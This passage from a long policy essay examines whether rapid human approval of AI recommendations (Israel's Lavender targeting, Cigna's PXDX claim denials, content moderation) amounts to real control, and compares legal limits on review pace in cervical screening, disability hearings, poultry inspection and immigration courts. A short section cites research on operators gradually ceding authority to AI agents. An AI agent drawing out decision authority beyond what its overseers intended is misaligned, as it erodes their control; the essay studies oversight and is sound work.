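Some cases really are easy, such as obvious nudity or a copy of a known spam message, because there is nothing else to examine.

Armies also allow quick judgments in some circumstances. Cox quotes US military doctrine from 2012, since superseded, on estimating how many civilians a strike might harm. Certified analysts normally make this estimate in an operations centre. If a target may soon disappear, a forward observer or the aircrew can make a shorter "field" estimate, usually spoken over the radio or to a colleague. The doctrine calls this a "degraded mode" that increases risk. It requires people to use tables prepared in advance, include a certified analyst in the approval chain, and record the estimate for later review.

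The field estimate is quick because other people have done much of the work beforehand, and the army accepts the extra risk because waiting can also do harm. That defence does not apply to targets that could have waited, and Elliott believes most of the early targets in Gaza could have.

B.'s check was also quick because B. was only checking whether a voice was male, which takes seconds. Establishing whether the speaker belongs to Hamas takes much longer, so a few seconds are enough only if the case can be decided on the speaker's sex alone.

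Reviewers who average only seconds per case can also spend more time on some cases than on others. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were happier with other approaches, such as learning where the AI tended to award undeserved points, concentrating on borderline grades, or picking answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

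The first two of these approaches could lead reviewers to properly examine the cases most likely to be wrong, but picking enjoyable cases probably would not. Reviewers leave other cases unexamined under any of these approaches, so the argument still applies to those. The workshop was also a design workshop, which is better evidence of how people approach such a task than of how many errors they catch.

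### Whether someone else examines the grounds

Mimran and Dahan call the reported 20-second check "alarming" if the account is accurate, but describe it as a very preliminary step. They say a suggested target then goes to a "target room", where legal and operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers check the facts and the law, and sometimes reject the target. If that happened for every name, B.'s check was only a first filter, and the argument fails for Lavender.

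But this describes the formal process, and the officers' accounts suggest that it came under strain. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the officers told the *Guardian* that several people used to discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign it off, but that the pressure to find targets faster grew after October 7. That does not establish that the lawyers stopped reviewing targets.

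Mimran and Dahan share some of the critics' concerns. They write that a commander with little time may not meet the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting. They recommend that the additional approvals take place "without exceptions".

A later review adds most when the reviewer has different evidence. Suppose an analyst and a lawyer each miss half of the mistaken targets. If their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the mistakes get through. But if the lawyer sees only the analyst's file and misses the same targets, half get through and the second review adds nothing. The IDF says commanders judge proportionality using all the information available to them before a strike. Their judgment can't correct a misidentification if that information includes the same mistake.

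Elliott and Cox disagree about how separate the stages should be. According to Mimran and Dahan, an Israeli system called Fire Factory helps prioritise targets, calculate ammunition and propose the timing, which combines two phases of the usual process. Elliott considers this a warning sign because he thinks intelligence staff should develop targets independently of the operations staff who choose the weapons. He cites an official Australian inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan, in which a witness said operations staff had undercut the intelligence staff's ability to do their own analysis.

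Cox replies that no such "firewall" exists and that the two groups protect civilians better by working closely together. Neither group approves targets, so he sees a separation between those who advise and those who authorise an attack. People working in the same room can still check each other's evidence, but sharing a room makes it easier for everyone to rely on the same mistaken file.

Elliott also cites Todd Huntley, another military lawyer with targeting experience, who argues that legal advisers have to attend the planning meetings because they can't understand a strike well enough if they join moments before it. By this standard, a lawyer who has followed a target for days could responsibly approve it in seconds, while one who first sees the file at the end might need far longer than the 17 minutes available by Elliott's figures.

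Appeals are a much weaker substitute. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that a right to human review after a decision relies on the people harmed by the decision to request it, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so. If only 5 percent of patients appeal a PXDX denial, as Cigna estimated, the other 95 percent get no review on appeal. A doctor's office may correct the code on some of those claims, but correcting a code doesn't involve examining whether the original refusal was medically justified.

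### Control through rules and audits

People can also control a system without looking at each case, by deciding what it recommends and checking its results. Elliott explains that Lavender's users had to specify the characteristics of a Hamas member before the system could search for people who matched. His invented example of a bad specification is a male of fighting age who is connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. An officer could learn very little from such a match about whether the army may lawfully attack the person.

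The officers told +972 Magazine that commanders relaxed the criteria for targets and raised the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill, in some cases to hundreds for one senior target. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the magazine that how armies use these systems is a matter of "human decisions". If so, the bombing was not outside human control, because commanders decided roughly how many people to target and how many bystanders they were prepared to kill.

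This is a serious objection to the premise that control requires someone to examine the grounds for each outcome. A brewery, for example, controls the strength of its beer by testing one bottle from each batch. But controlling an error rate is different from controlling whom the errors affect. The Israeli army could estimate from its sample that about one name in ten was wrong, but it could not tell which of the unchecked names were wrong.

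Whether that is enough depends on what the organisation owes each person. Nobody has a strong claim to an individual review of a spam message. Soldiers, however, must do what is feasible to verify that each target is military, and many US states require a doctor to decide each medical denial. An organisation can't meet these duties just by knowing its average error rate.

An audit can still give people considerable control with a reasonable amount of effort. If an auditor checks n random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n. (This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the error rate at which a sample has a 5 percent chance of being clean.) So the rate is probably below 1 percent after 300 clean cases, and below 0.1 percent after 3,000.

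Auditing 3,000 of Cigna's 300,000 denials at four minutes each would take 200 hours, compared with 20,000 hours to review them all. Even an insurer that says it can't afford to review every denial could easily pay for an audit to find out how often its denials are wrong. But at an error rate of just 0.1 percent, 300 patients would have been wrongly denied, and the audit would find only about three of them.

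An audit also has to lead to a decision. Ynetnews reports that the Israeli army approved extensive use of Lavender after random checks. That approval was a form of human control, but it was also a choice to accept a great many wrong names. The army would have needed to check a new sample each time officers lowered the threshold.

### When human changes make things worse

Green argues that even people with enough time and authority to change an algorithm's recommendation may make the outcome worse. In the United States, judges have often rejected a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can increase people's trust in wrong answers, and training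 does not eliminate automation bias.

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work reliably, and that they encourage governments to adopt bad algorithms by making the algorithms seem safe.

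One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, and one that does needs a better safeguard than a judge's freedom to ignore it.

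Green's evidence is a reason to doubt that more human control will always help, but it does not make a one-second approval a form of control. A judge who overrides good advice out of prejudice still controls the outcome, though badly.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can look up the right answer. Reviewers can do better when the answer is in the file. The law students who checked default judgments corrected most of their AI assistant's mistakes. Green also acknowledges a study in which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Extra time is therefore more likely to help a doctor checking a patient's record than a judge predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

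Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone and proposes conditions for using them. A government agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the proposal. If the algorithm is so unreliable that people must constantly override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. These requirements could keep a bad system from reaching overloaded reviewers. Like other forms of control by rule, they would do less for people whose unusual circumstances lead a generally good system to get their cases wrong.

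Later work is more hopeful about improving the reviewer's role. Faas and colleagues use Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can weaken), and the intention to do the job properly. Kasneci and Kasneci agree with Green that much human oversight is "fictional", but recommend changes such as minimum time budgets for safety-critical reviews, access to the original evidence, and a written justification in the reviewer's own words.

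Green had called the potential of such improvements an open empirical question, and considered it promising to ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's answer. But most of these remedies take time. Nobody can form an independent opinion of a claim and write a sentence about it in 1.2 seconds, so an organisation that adopted them could no longer approve claims in seconds.

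### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that a person's signature proves a human was in control, although organisations sometimes cite it as proof. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by the readings they did have, shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage focused on human error, although managers had ignored repeated problems with the equipment and designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

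Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation. Computers do much of the flying, but US rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish argues that control is now spread across many people and machines, while responsibility still falls mostly on the nearest operator.

Operators aren't unfairly blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to its software and manufacturer. The technicians could only learn of the fault from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had had months to find the cause. Elish expects operators to be at greater risk of unfair blame immediately after a highly publicised accident.

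Green describes a case closer to the approval of AI recommendations. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. The chief had also said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to rely on a system they knew made many mistakes.

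In the lawsuits over fast approvals, however, the main defendant has usually been the organisation. Bock sued Gulko's law firm, and patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth. People can also use the machine to excuse themselves. The technology journalist Brian Merchant told +972 Magazine that military AI "provides a rationale to be more violent". A signature is therefore poor evidence of who controlled a decision and an unreliable guide to who will be blamed for it.

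### How far the argument succeeds

The argument is most convincing for PXDX. People at Cigna controlled the general policy through its list of accepted diagnoses. But Cigna estimated that most denials would not be appealed, and without an appeal nobody examined whether the patient needed the test. The doctor's signature did not give anyone control over that question.

With Lavender, someone controlled the decision to attack each man if the people in the target room examined fresh evidence about him. If they relied instead on an identification that B. had approved after listening to a voice, nobody controlled whether the army had the right man, although commanders still controlled the scale of the campaign.

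In content moderation, approval in seconds can amount to human control when a person can judge the post at a glance, but not when the post needs more time than the review-time target allows. There is too little evidence to decide for Maven, where a 45-second approval could be the last step in weeks of careful work or the only time anyone looked at the military target.

### Whether control disappears suddenly or by degrees

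Bollinger and colleagues describe a slow loss of control in organisations that use AI agents. As the agents prove useful, operators lose track of what the agents have done and "gradually transfer decision-making authority they never intended to give". This can happen without any agent evading its supervisors, so Bollinger and colleagues recommend watching how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does.

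An order can also change control overnight, as when the Israeli army stopped requiring officers to examine the intelligence behind the names Lavender produced. This differs from the collapse that Romanchuk and Bondar predict, because the officers might have been able to examine more if the army had required it.

Reviewers may also lose control over some kinds of error but not others. B.'s check could catch almost every woman on the list but almost none of the wrongly identified men. Asking which mistakes a reviewer would catch is therefore more informative than asking whether the reviewer is in control overall.

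Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking the average review time, the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, and how often they override a recommendation or refer it to someone else. The average is less useful than the spread of review times at different workloads. If reviewers gradually become less thorough, most of their times should shorten a little as the queue grows. If they give up on some cases, a cluster of times should appear near the minimum needed to click "approve", while the rest stay much the same. Many approval systems probably already record these times.

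Override rates need more care. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that reviewers reject, and f the share of correct recommendations that they reject by mistake, then

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer might reject 40 of these and 10 of the correct ones. Someone who rejects one case in twenty at random would also reject about 50, but only two or three of those would be wrong. Both have an override rate of 5 percent. But the difference between d, the share of wrong recommendations rejected, and f, the share of correct ones rejected, is 79 percentage points for the careful reviewer and zero for the random one. If the difference is zero, approval doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is right, and the review is nominal however long it takes.

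Seeded errors measure d directly, and a second opinion on a sample of rejected cases helps to estimate f. To find out whether control disappears suddenly, an organisation would have to repeat the test at several workloads and include each kind of mistake that matters. It would also need enough seeded errors, because with 50 of them and a catch rate of 50 percent, chance alone can move the result by about 14 percentage points either way. That could hide a gradual decline or make one look like a collapse. An insurer can withdraw a false denial before the letter goes out, but an army can't safely put a false target among real ones. It would have to run the test in exercises, where reviewers may have more time and less fear than in a war.

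## Legal limits on the pace of human review in other kinds of work

US federal rules cap the number of cervical smears one person may examine in a day and the number of chickens that may pass a government inspector in a minute. For several years, the Social Security Administration also limited how many disability cases it gave each judge. Of these, cervical screening is the closest precedent for reviewing AI recommendations. Since 2003, many laboratories have used a computer to pick out the parts of each slide that most need attention, but a person still decides whether the cells look normal.

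### One hundred slides a day

A cytotechnologist reads a cervical smear, or Pap test, by searching a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. Most slides are normal, so a cytotechnologist who barely looks will still usually be right, and the patient can't tell whether a negative result came from a careful reading.

In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story headlined "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush". *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) credits the story with opening the way to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that before 1988 some screeners were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

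The rule is section 493.1274 of title 42 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or do those 100 in less than an eight-hour workday. A person who screens for fewer hours gets a proportionally lower limit:

maximum slides = 100 × hours spent screening / 8.

The rule therefore sets a minimum average review time of 4.8 minutes per slide. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that even a laboratory with one slide a year could theoretically break the rule by screening it in four minutes. Slides examined at a second laboratory and slides that a pathologist screens first count towards the same limit. Because the minimum is an average, a screener can rush some slides and spend longer on others.

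Under the regulation, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months, partly by having someone re-examine 10 percent of the cases the screener called negative. Bredt estimated that supervisors set the limit at the maximum for 95 to 99 percent of screeners.

If a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person examined that day, and prove it has done so before it can pass inspection. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself. He found breaches with a calculator, and the laboratory was always surprised. Staff typically checked that nobody had gone over 100 slides but did not compare the count with the hours worked. An inspection report, *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), cites one laboratory for failing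 to ensure that it recorded how many slides its staff examined and how long they took.

### When a computer chose where to look

In 2003, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for a cytotechnologist to examine. The manufacturer's instructions require this review for every slide the computer screens (Hologic, 2021). If all 22 fields look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist has to review the whole slide.

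The approved instructions allowed 200 slides a day. A rival system approved in 2008, which selects ten fields, had a limit of 170. These limits had legal force because the 1988 law's regulations require laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices. The permitted pace therefore doubled, although the regulation's limit of 100 did not change.

The evidence for the higher limit was thin. According to Faison (2012), the trials aimed to show only that computer-aided screening was as accurate as manual screening, because the researchers expected it to be faster. The time saved was meant to go into screening more slides. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, point out that nobody in the ThinPrep trial screened at the highest reported rates. One screener's average of 230 slides a day was extrapolated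 from 4.5 hours of work a day, and the top figure of 320 came from multiplying a screener's best hourly rate by eight.

Laboratories also disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. In 2010 the FDA settled this by giving each kind of review a weight, which Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, converts into minutes:

| Review | Counts as | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
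| Selected fields only | half a slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

The weighted total may not exceed 100 slides a day. If a quarter of the slides need both reviews, the average slide counts as 0.75, and a screener may examine 133 a day. A screener who never finds a reason to look beyond the selected fields may examine 200.

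The weights make sense as estimates of time, but a slide counts three times as much toward the daily limit if the screener becomes suspicious of it. Bredt saw some merit in the complaint that this penalises people for finding abnormalities. A laboratory that wants to maximise output has a reason to prefer screeners who are rarely suspicious.

### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh and colleagues tested how fast three cytotechnologists at an Indianapolis laboratory could work with the ThinPrep system without losing accuracy. Over eight weeks, the three screened 9,667 smears, first at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally with a target about 15 percent above that. Their colleagues rescreened every smear.

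| | Usual speed | With the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The screeners saved time partly by giving fewer slides a full review. They told the researchers that they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them look further, and two of them used a timer to keep up. At times they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They set themselves a quota, although none was compulsory, and felt guilty about thinking less about patients.

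This study is small, and the slides in the later weeks may have contained fewer abnormalities. The counts for individual screeners imply that they reported 8.6 percent as abnormal at the end, not 8.3. The rise in missed abnormalities was not statistically significant on the raw numbers. But Elsheikh reports that a study of the rival system by Levi and colleagues had similar results. Elsheikh adds that most of the missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields the computer had selected, so the screeners had usually failed to recognise abnormalities that were in front of them.

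Under the FDA's weights, the final pace of 118.5 slides a day counts as about 83 slides. The legal maximum for the 6.7 hours a day that the screeners spent on them is about 84, so they could have worked at this pace every day without breaking the rule. Their usual pace counts as about 66 slides. Professional guidance in CAP Today recommends that a laboratory's average not exceed 70, which is above the screeners' usual pace but below their final one.

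Routine rescreening of negative slides would probably not reveal such a decline quickly. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening catches about 30 percent of missed abnormalities. At that rate, a laboratory that rescreens a random tenth of its negative slides would find about 3 percent of the abnormalities it missed.

### Where the number came from

Gutierrez describes the limit of 100 as expert consensus, and Moriarty told Paxton that the numbers were "just decided upon without any scientific backing". Some places set lower limits. California allows 80 slides a day, and PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the UK and 25 to 50 in Italy.

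Later measurements gave some support to the American figure as an estimate of how long people take. Gutierrez reports that when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied 102 screeners, the median time for a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes the rule allows, though slower screeners needed more. He proposed that the imaging device calculate each person's workload from their own recent speed, within limits, instead of applying the same weights to everyone. That would suit slow, careful screeners, but a screener's usual speed is not evidence that the speed is safe.

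Moriarty considered workload limits one of the main reasons screening had improved since 1988, and much more effective than testing screeners on sample slides. But the same reforms also introduced rescreening and reviews of past slides, and laboratories later adopted tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer and better ways of preparing samples, so nobody can separate the limit's effect from the effects of these changes. The best evidence for having some limit is that accuracy fell when screeners hurried, but the case for setting it at 100 slides in particular is weak.

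A limit set by regulation is also hard to correct. Birdsong (2012) urged a federal advisory committee to let the maximum change within a reasonable time when robust new evidence appeared. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told the same committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that adjusting the numbers alone would not be enough. New York requires laboratories to assess screeners every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device, and every six months otherwise, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026).

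### Disability judges who decided too many cases

Someone denied disability benefits by the Social Security Administration (SSA) can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. One judge disposed of 3,620 cases in fiscal year 2010, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017). In a 2,000-hour working year, that is 33 minutes per case, including any hearing. Judges' approval rates ranged from 8.6 to 99.7 percent, and most of those who approved the most claims were also among the fastest in their offices.

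Approving a claim takes less work than refusing one. The Social Security Administration (SSA) estimated that drafting a sound decision took about four hours for a full approval and eight for a refusal, though staff often do the writing. Since 2007 the SSA had expected each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013) reports that the judges' union sued that year, alleging that some judges, to clear cases faster, awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied. Patent examiners had a similar incentive, and they granted more doubtful patents when they had fewer hours.

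Starting in fiscal year 2012, managers limited new assignments to 1,200 cases per judge per year. By 2015 they had lowered the limit to 760, which gives a judge about 2.6 hours per case. Managers didn't need penalties to enforce the limit, because a judge who reached it received no more new cases. However, the limit didn't prevent judges from deciding the cases they were assigned hastily.

The average approval rate fell from 67 percent in 2010 to 55 percent in 2016, and the share of judges who decided at least 500 cases fell from 59 to 26 percent. The ceiling probably explains some of the fall in output, but the agency was also reviewing decisions and retraining judges. One judge's approval rate fell from 96 to 76 percent after two reviews and a training course.

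A lower approval rate doesn't prove that decisions improved. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) found that judges' approval rates still ranged from 6 to 95 percent in 2023. Yet for most of the 24 judges with the highest or lowest rates, the agency's appeals body agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed.

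By 2023 the Social Security Administration (SSA) had dropped both its limit of 760 decisions a year per judge and its expected minimum of 500 to 700. The limit would not have affected any judge that year, since judges decided an average of 301 cases and none decided more than 609. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SSA had not documented how it chose the expected minimum or formally reviewed it since. Of the 54 judges GAO surveyed, 47 said the expected minimum was too high.

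### Chickens and the inspector at the end of the line

US law requires a federal inspector to inspect the carcass of every chicken that a plant processes for sale across state lines, so the speed of the line determines how long the inspector has. The Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service sets different limits for different inspection systems, as its *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) explains. Under an older system, each inspector may check up to 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds. Under a system introduced in 2014, company employees first remove or trim bad carcasses, and one inspector at the end of the line checks up to 140 birds a minute. At that speed, the inspector has 0.43 seconds per bird, about a third of the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim.

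In February 2026, FSIS proposed raising the limit to 175 birds a minute, or 0.34 seconds each. Plants in a pilot project had already been running at that speed, and others had received waivers since 2018. FSIS relies partly on a study of 97 plants, which found no significant increase in *Salmonella* or in recorded food-safety violations at plants allowed to run faster.

That is reassuring about contamination, but it is little evidence of how well inspectors work at higher speeds. Inspectors can't see *Salmonella* on a carcass, however long they look. Plants also needed a good *Salmonella* record to get a waiver, and several plants with waivers ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute instead of 175. Finding out whether inspectors miss more at higher speeds would require measuring how many visible defects they catch.

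The National Chicken Council (2026), an industry group, argues that sorting carcasses is a low-value use of inspectors' time and that they do more for food safety away from the line. If so, it might be better to inspect fewer birds more thoroughly, but the law requires that every bird be inspected. So FSIS can only keep raising the line speed and maintain that the inspection is still effective.

Faster lines may also injure workers. An FSIS-commissioned study completed in January 2025 concluded that faster evisceration lines were not associated with a higher risk of muscle and joint disorders. Western Livestock Journal reports that union leaders still expect more injuries. The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) also oppose the change. FSIS says it has no authority over plant workers' safety, and proposes to stop requiring plants to confirm each year that they monitor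 it.

The limit is expensive for the industry. In its middle scenario, FSIS estimates that relaxing the limit would bring annual benefits of $386 million and costs of $202 million. The agency had already gone further with pork in a 2019 rule, which removed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for plants under a newer inspection system and let them choose their own speed as long as they kept the process under control (FSIS, *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System*, 2026).

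Inspectors in both industries still have the power to slow the line. Under the poultry proposal, the inspector in charge could order this whenever the plant loses control of its process or proper inspection becomes impossible. This works faster than rescreening slides months later, but it depends on the inspector being willing to slow down a whole plant.

### Quotas for immigration judges

Some governments set a minimum pace instead. From October 2018, US immigration judges had to complete at least 700 cases a year to get a satisfactory rating. The Justice Department ended the requirement in October 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*. Government Executive's *Biden Admin. Suspends Immigration Judge Quotas, Prompting Similar Requests Elsewhere* (2021) reports that Social Security judges then asked for the same relief,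 saying they were giving up thousands of hours of leave to keep up with their own caseloads.

The immigration quota of 700 cases and the disability ceiling of 760 are similar in size but have opposite effects on review time. In a 2,000-hour year, a judge who meets the quota can spend at most 2.9 hours per case on average, while a judge under the ceiling can spend at least 2.6. A judge who needs four hours for a difficult case has to spend less time on other cases to meet the quota, but doesn't have to under the ceiling.

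In September 2025, the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the immigration courts, introduced targets for whole courts. It chose not to bring back quotas for individual judges, complaining that critics had misrepresented them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR issues Policy Memorandum 25-47 specifying agency adjudication priorities*. One target is to complete, within a year, 95 percent of cases in which the person is not detained. AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, calls this mathematically impossible because the average pending case was already 636 days old. In its memo, EOIR says that judges keep discretion over their schedules and that it does not mean to dictate the outcome of any case.

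Judges can face heavy pressure without a personal quota. EOIR announced that the courts had completed more than 722,000 cases in the first eleven months of the 2025 fiscal year, a record. Over that year the number of permanent judges fell from 735 to 634, according to EOIR's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026). That is roughly 1,000 cases or more per judge, well above the old quota of 700. Some of these cases may have ended without a full hearing, so the average doesn't show how long judges spent on contested ones. EOIR has since hired 312 judges, which is the way to cut a backlog without shortening reviews.

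### What made limits workable

A limit is easiest to enforce when outsiders can count the units of work. Slides are fairly easy to count, though the FDA still had to decide when one counts as half a slide. Disability cases are harder to compare because one file may contain a few pages and another thousands. The limit must also specify hours, or a screener could examine 100 slides in a morning. Court orders against debt-collection lawyers avoided these problems by listing the documents a lawyer must read.

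None of these limits was based on a known safe rate. The smear limit came from expert opinion, and the disability ceiling fell by more than a third in three years. Cervical screening had a way to check whether the rate was too high, since a second person can re-examine the same slide and a later biopsy may show who was right. Disability decisions have no such test, because two judges can reasonably disagree about the same file. For poultry, FSIS measured contamination rather than what inspectors missed.

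Someone outside the organisation also has to check that limits are followed. Laboratories overlooked their own breaches until an inspector did the calculations, and an employer that profits from speed has little reason to look for them. The SSA managed without outside inspectors because its managers limited how many cases each judge received, so they did not have to catch anyone working too fast.

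Finally, the work has to be able to wait, and someone has to bear the consequences of the delay. A smear result can usually arrive a few days later without harm, and a laboratory that reaches its limit can send slides elsewhere or hire another screener. But a disabled person may go without income while their case waits for a judge. On a poultry line, the company loses money, and it can calculate the loss to the dollar and ask the government for a higher limit.

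## Limits on review rates for AI recommendations

A limit on how fast people approve AI recommendations could apply to each decision, each reviewer, the organisation, or the people who submit the work. The simplest version is a minimum time per decision, which software can enforce by keeping the "approve" button inactive for, say, two minutes. A maximum number of approvals per reviewer works like the American limit on how many cervical smears one person may screen, and lets a reviewer spend ten seconds on one case and ten minutes on the next. An output cap restricts how many recommendations an organisation may put into effect, based on the hours of review it has staffed. A submission limit reduces the amount of work that reaches reviewers by restricting how much people can send in.

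A minimum review time protects every case but wastes time on the easy ones. A daily maximum avoids that, though a company can meet it by hiring more reviewers who know less. An output cap makes whoever decides how many recommendations to generate and how many reviewers to employ responsible, and an inspector can check it with simple arithmetic on payroll records. But it doesn't control how the work is divided among reviewers. At Cigna, three doctors may have signed most of the denials, and a cap based on the whole medical staff would not have prevented that. An output cap would need a maximum per reviewer as well.

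The data protection, AI and insurance laws described earlier set none of these limits. Kasneci and Kasneci advise organisations to set minimum time budgets for safety-critical reviews, which is close to a minimum time per decision, but their advice has no legal force.

### The output cap in three fields

The formula for an output cap is

maximum output per day = reviewers × hours × 3,600 / minimum seconds per case.

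The table applies it to one case from each field. The minimum times are assumptions, except for the four minutes, which is the time Cigna allowed for a prior authorization.

| Case | Reviewers | Hours a day | Minimum per case | Cap per day | Actual number per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israeli air strikes, October 2023 | 10 lawyers on duty at any time (Elliott's estimate) | 24 | 30 minutes | 480 | 864 |
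| Cigna's PXDX denials, early 2022 | 70 doctors | 6 | 4 minutes | 6,300 | about 7,500 |
| TikTok's removals in the EU, early 2026 | 2,670 moderators (3,738 people working five days in seven) | 6 | 1 minute | about 961,000 | about 575,000 |

The Israeli air force would have needed 18 lawyers on duty instead of ten to keep striking 36 targets an hour. Cigna looks close to compliance only if its doctors did nothing except PXDX denials. If they spent half their day on these denials, the cap would be 3,150.

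TikTok's moderators could apparently have spent a minute checking each removal. However, posts they review and leave online would also count towards the cap, and TikTok's figures don't include the number of those posts. At two minutes per post, the cap would fall to about 481,000, below the number of removals, so the choice of minimum review time matters more than anything else in the formula.

### How long the minimum should be

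Naito suggests that institutions use their own records to set reviewers' workloads. For each type of task, an institution would plot reviewers' daily workload against their errors and keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise. This is sensible, but it depends on the institution knowing about its errors, and an institution whose reviewers skim cases will find few of them.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best checking time from the costs on each side. The model uses the same detection curve as the one for errors caught after t seconds, with κ as the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A reviewer should keep checking until another minute would save less than a minute of trouble later, which happens after

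V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

Here q is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the loss from a missed error, and R is the work of fixing an error the reviewer catches, with c and R both measured in minutes of work. If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, and an error takes up 10 minutes if it is caught and 600 if it is missed, which puts q† at about 0.85 percent. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the best review time is about nine minutes each. If the AI improves until only 1 percent are wrong, the best time drops to 50 seconds. If the error rate stays at 5 percent but a missed error takes up a hundred times as long, the best time rises to 32 minutes. Because the best time can change this much, a legal minimum review time could easily be out of date within a year of a new model's release.

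The same formula also supports having a limit. Suppose the organisation bears only a tenth of the cost of its mistakes, because patients or bystanders bear the rest. Then, for the organisation, c is 60 minutes and q† rises to 10 percent. If its AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, it has no financial reason to check anything, and better information about error rates would not change that.

The model is harder to apply to a mistaken air strike, because nobody can sensibly express a death in minutes of work. It still suggests that the minimum review time should be much longer for a strike than for an insurance claim, even if the error rate is the same.

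### Naito's scheme

Naito designed a scheme for institutions that have to examine whatever outsiders send them, such as patent offices and scientific journals. The scheme limits how much work reaches reviewers. It doesn't rely on judgments of whether a submission is good, because a person making them would use up review time and an AI could get them wrong.

The scheme starts with a cost score, which estimates how much work a submission will cause from features a computer can count. For a patent application these are the number of claims (the numbered statements of what the patent would cover), the length of the text and the number of references. The formula is

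S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

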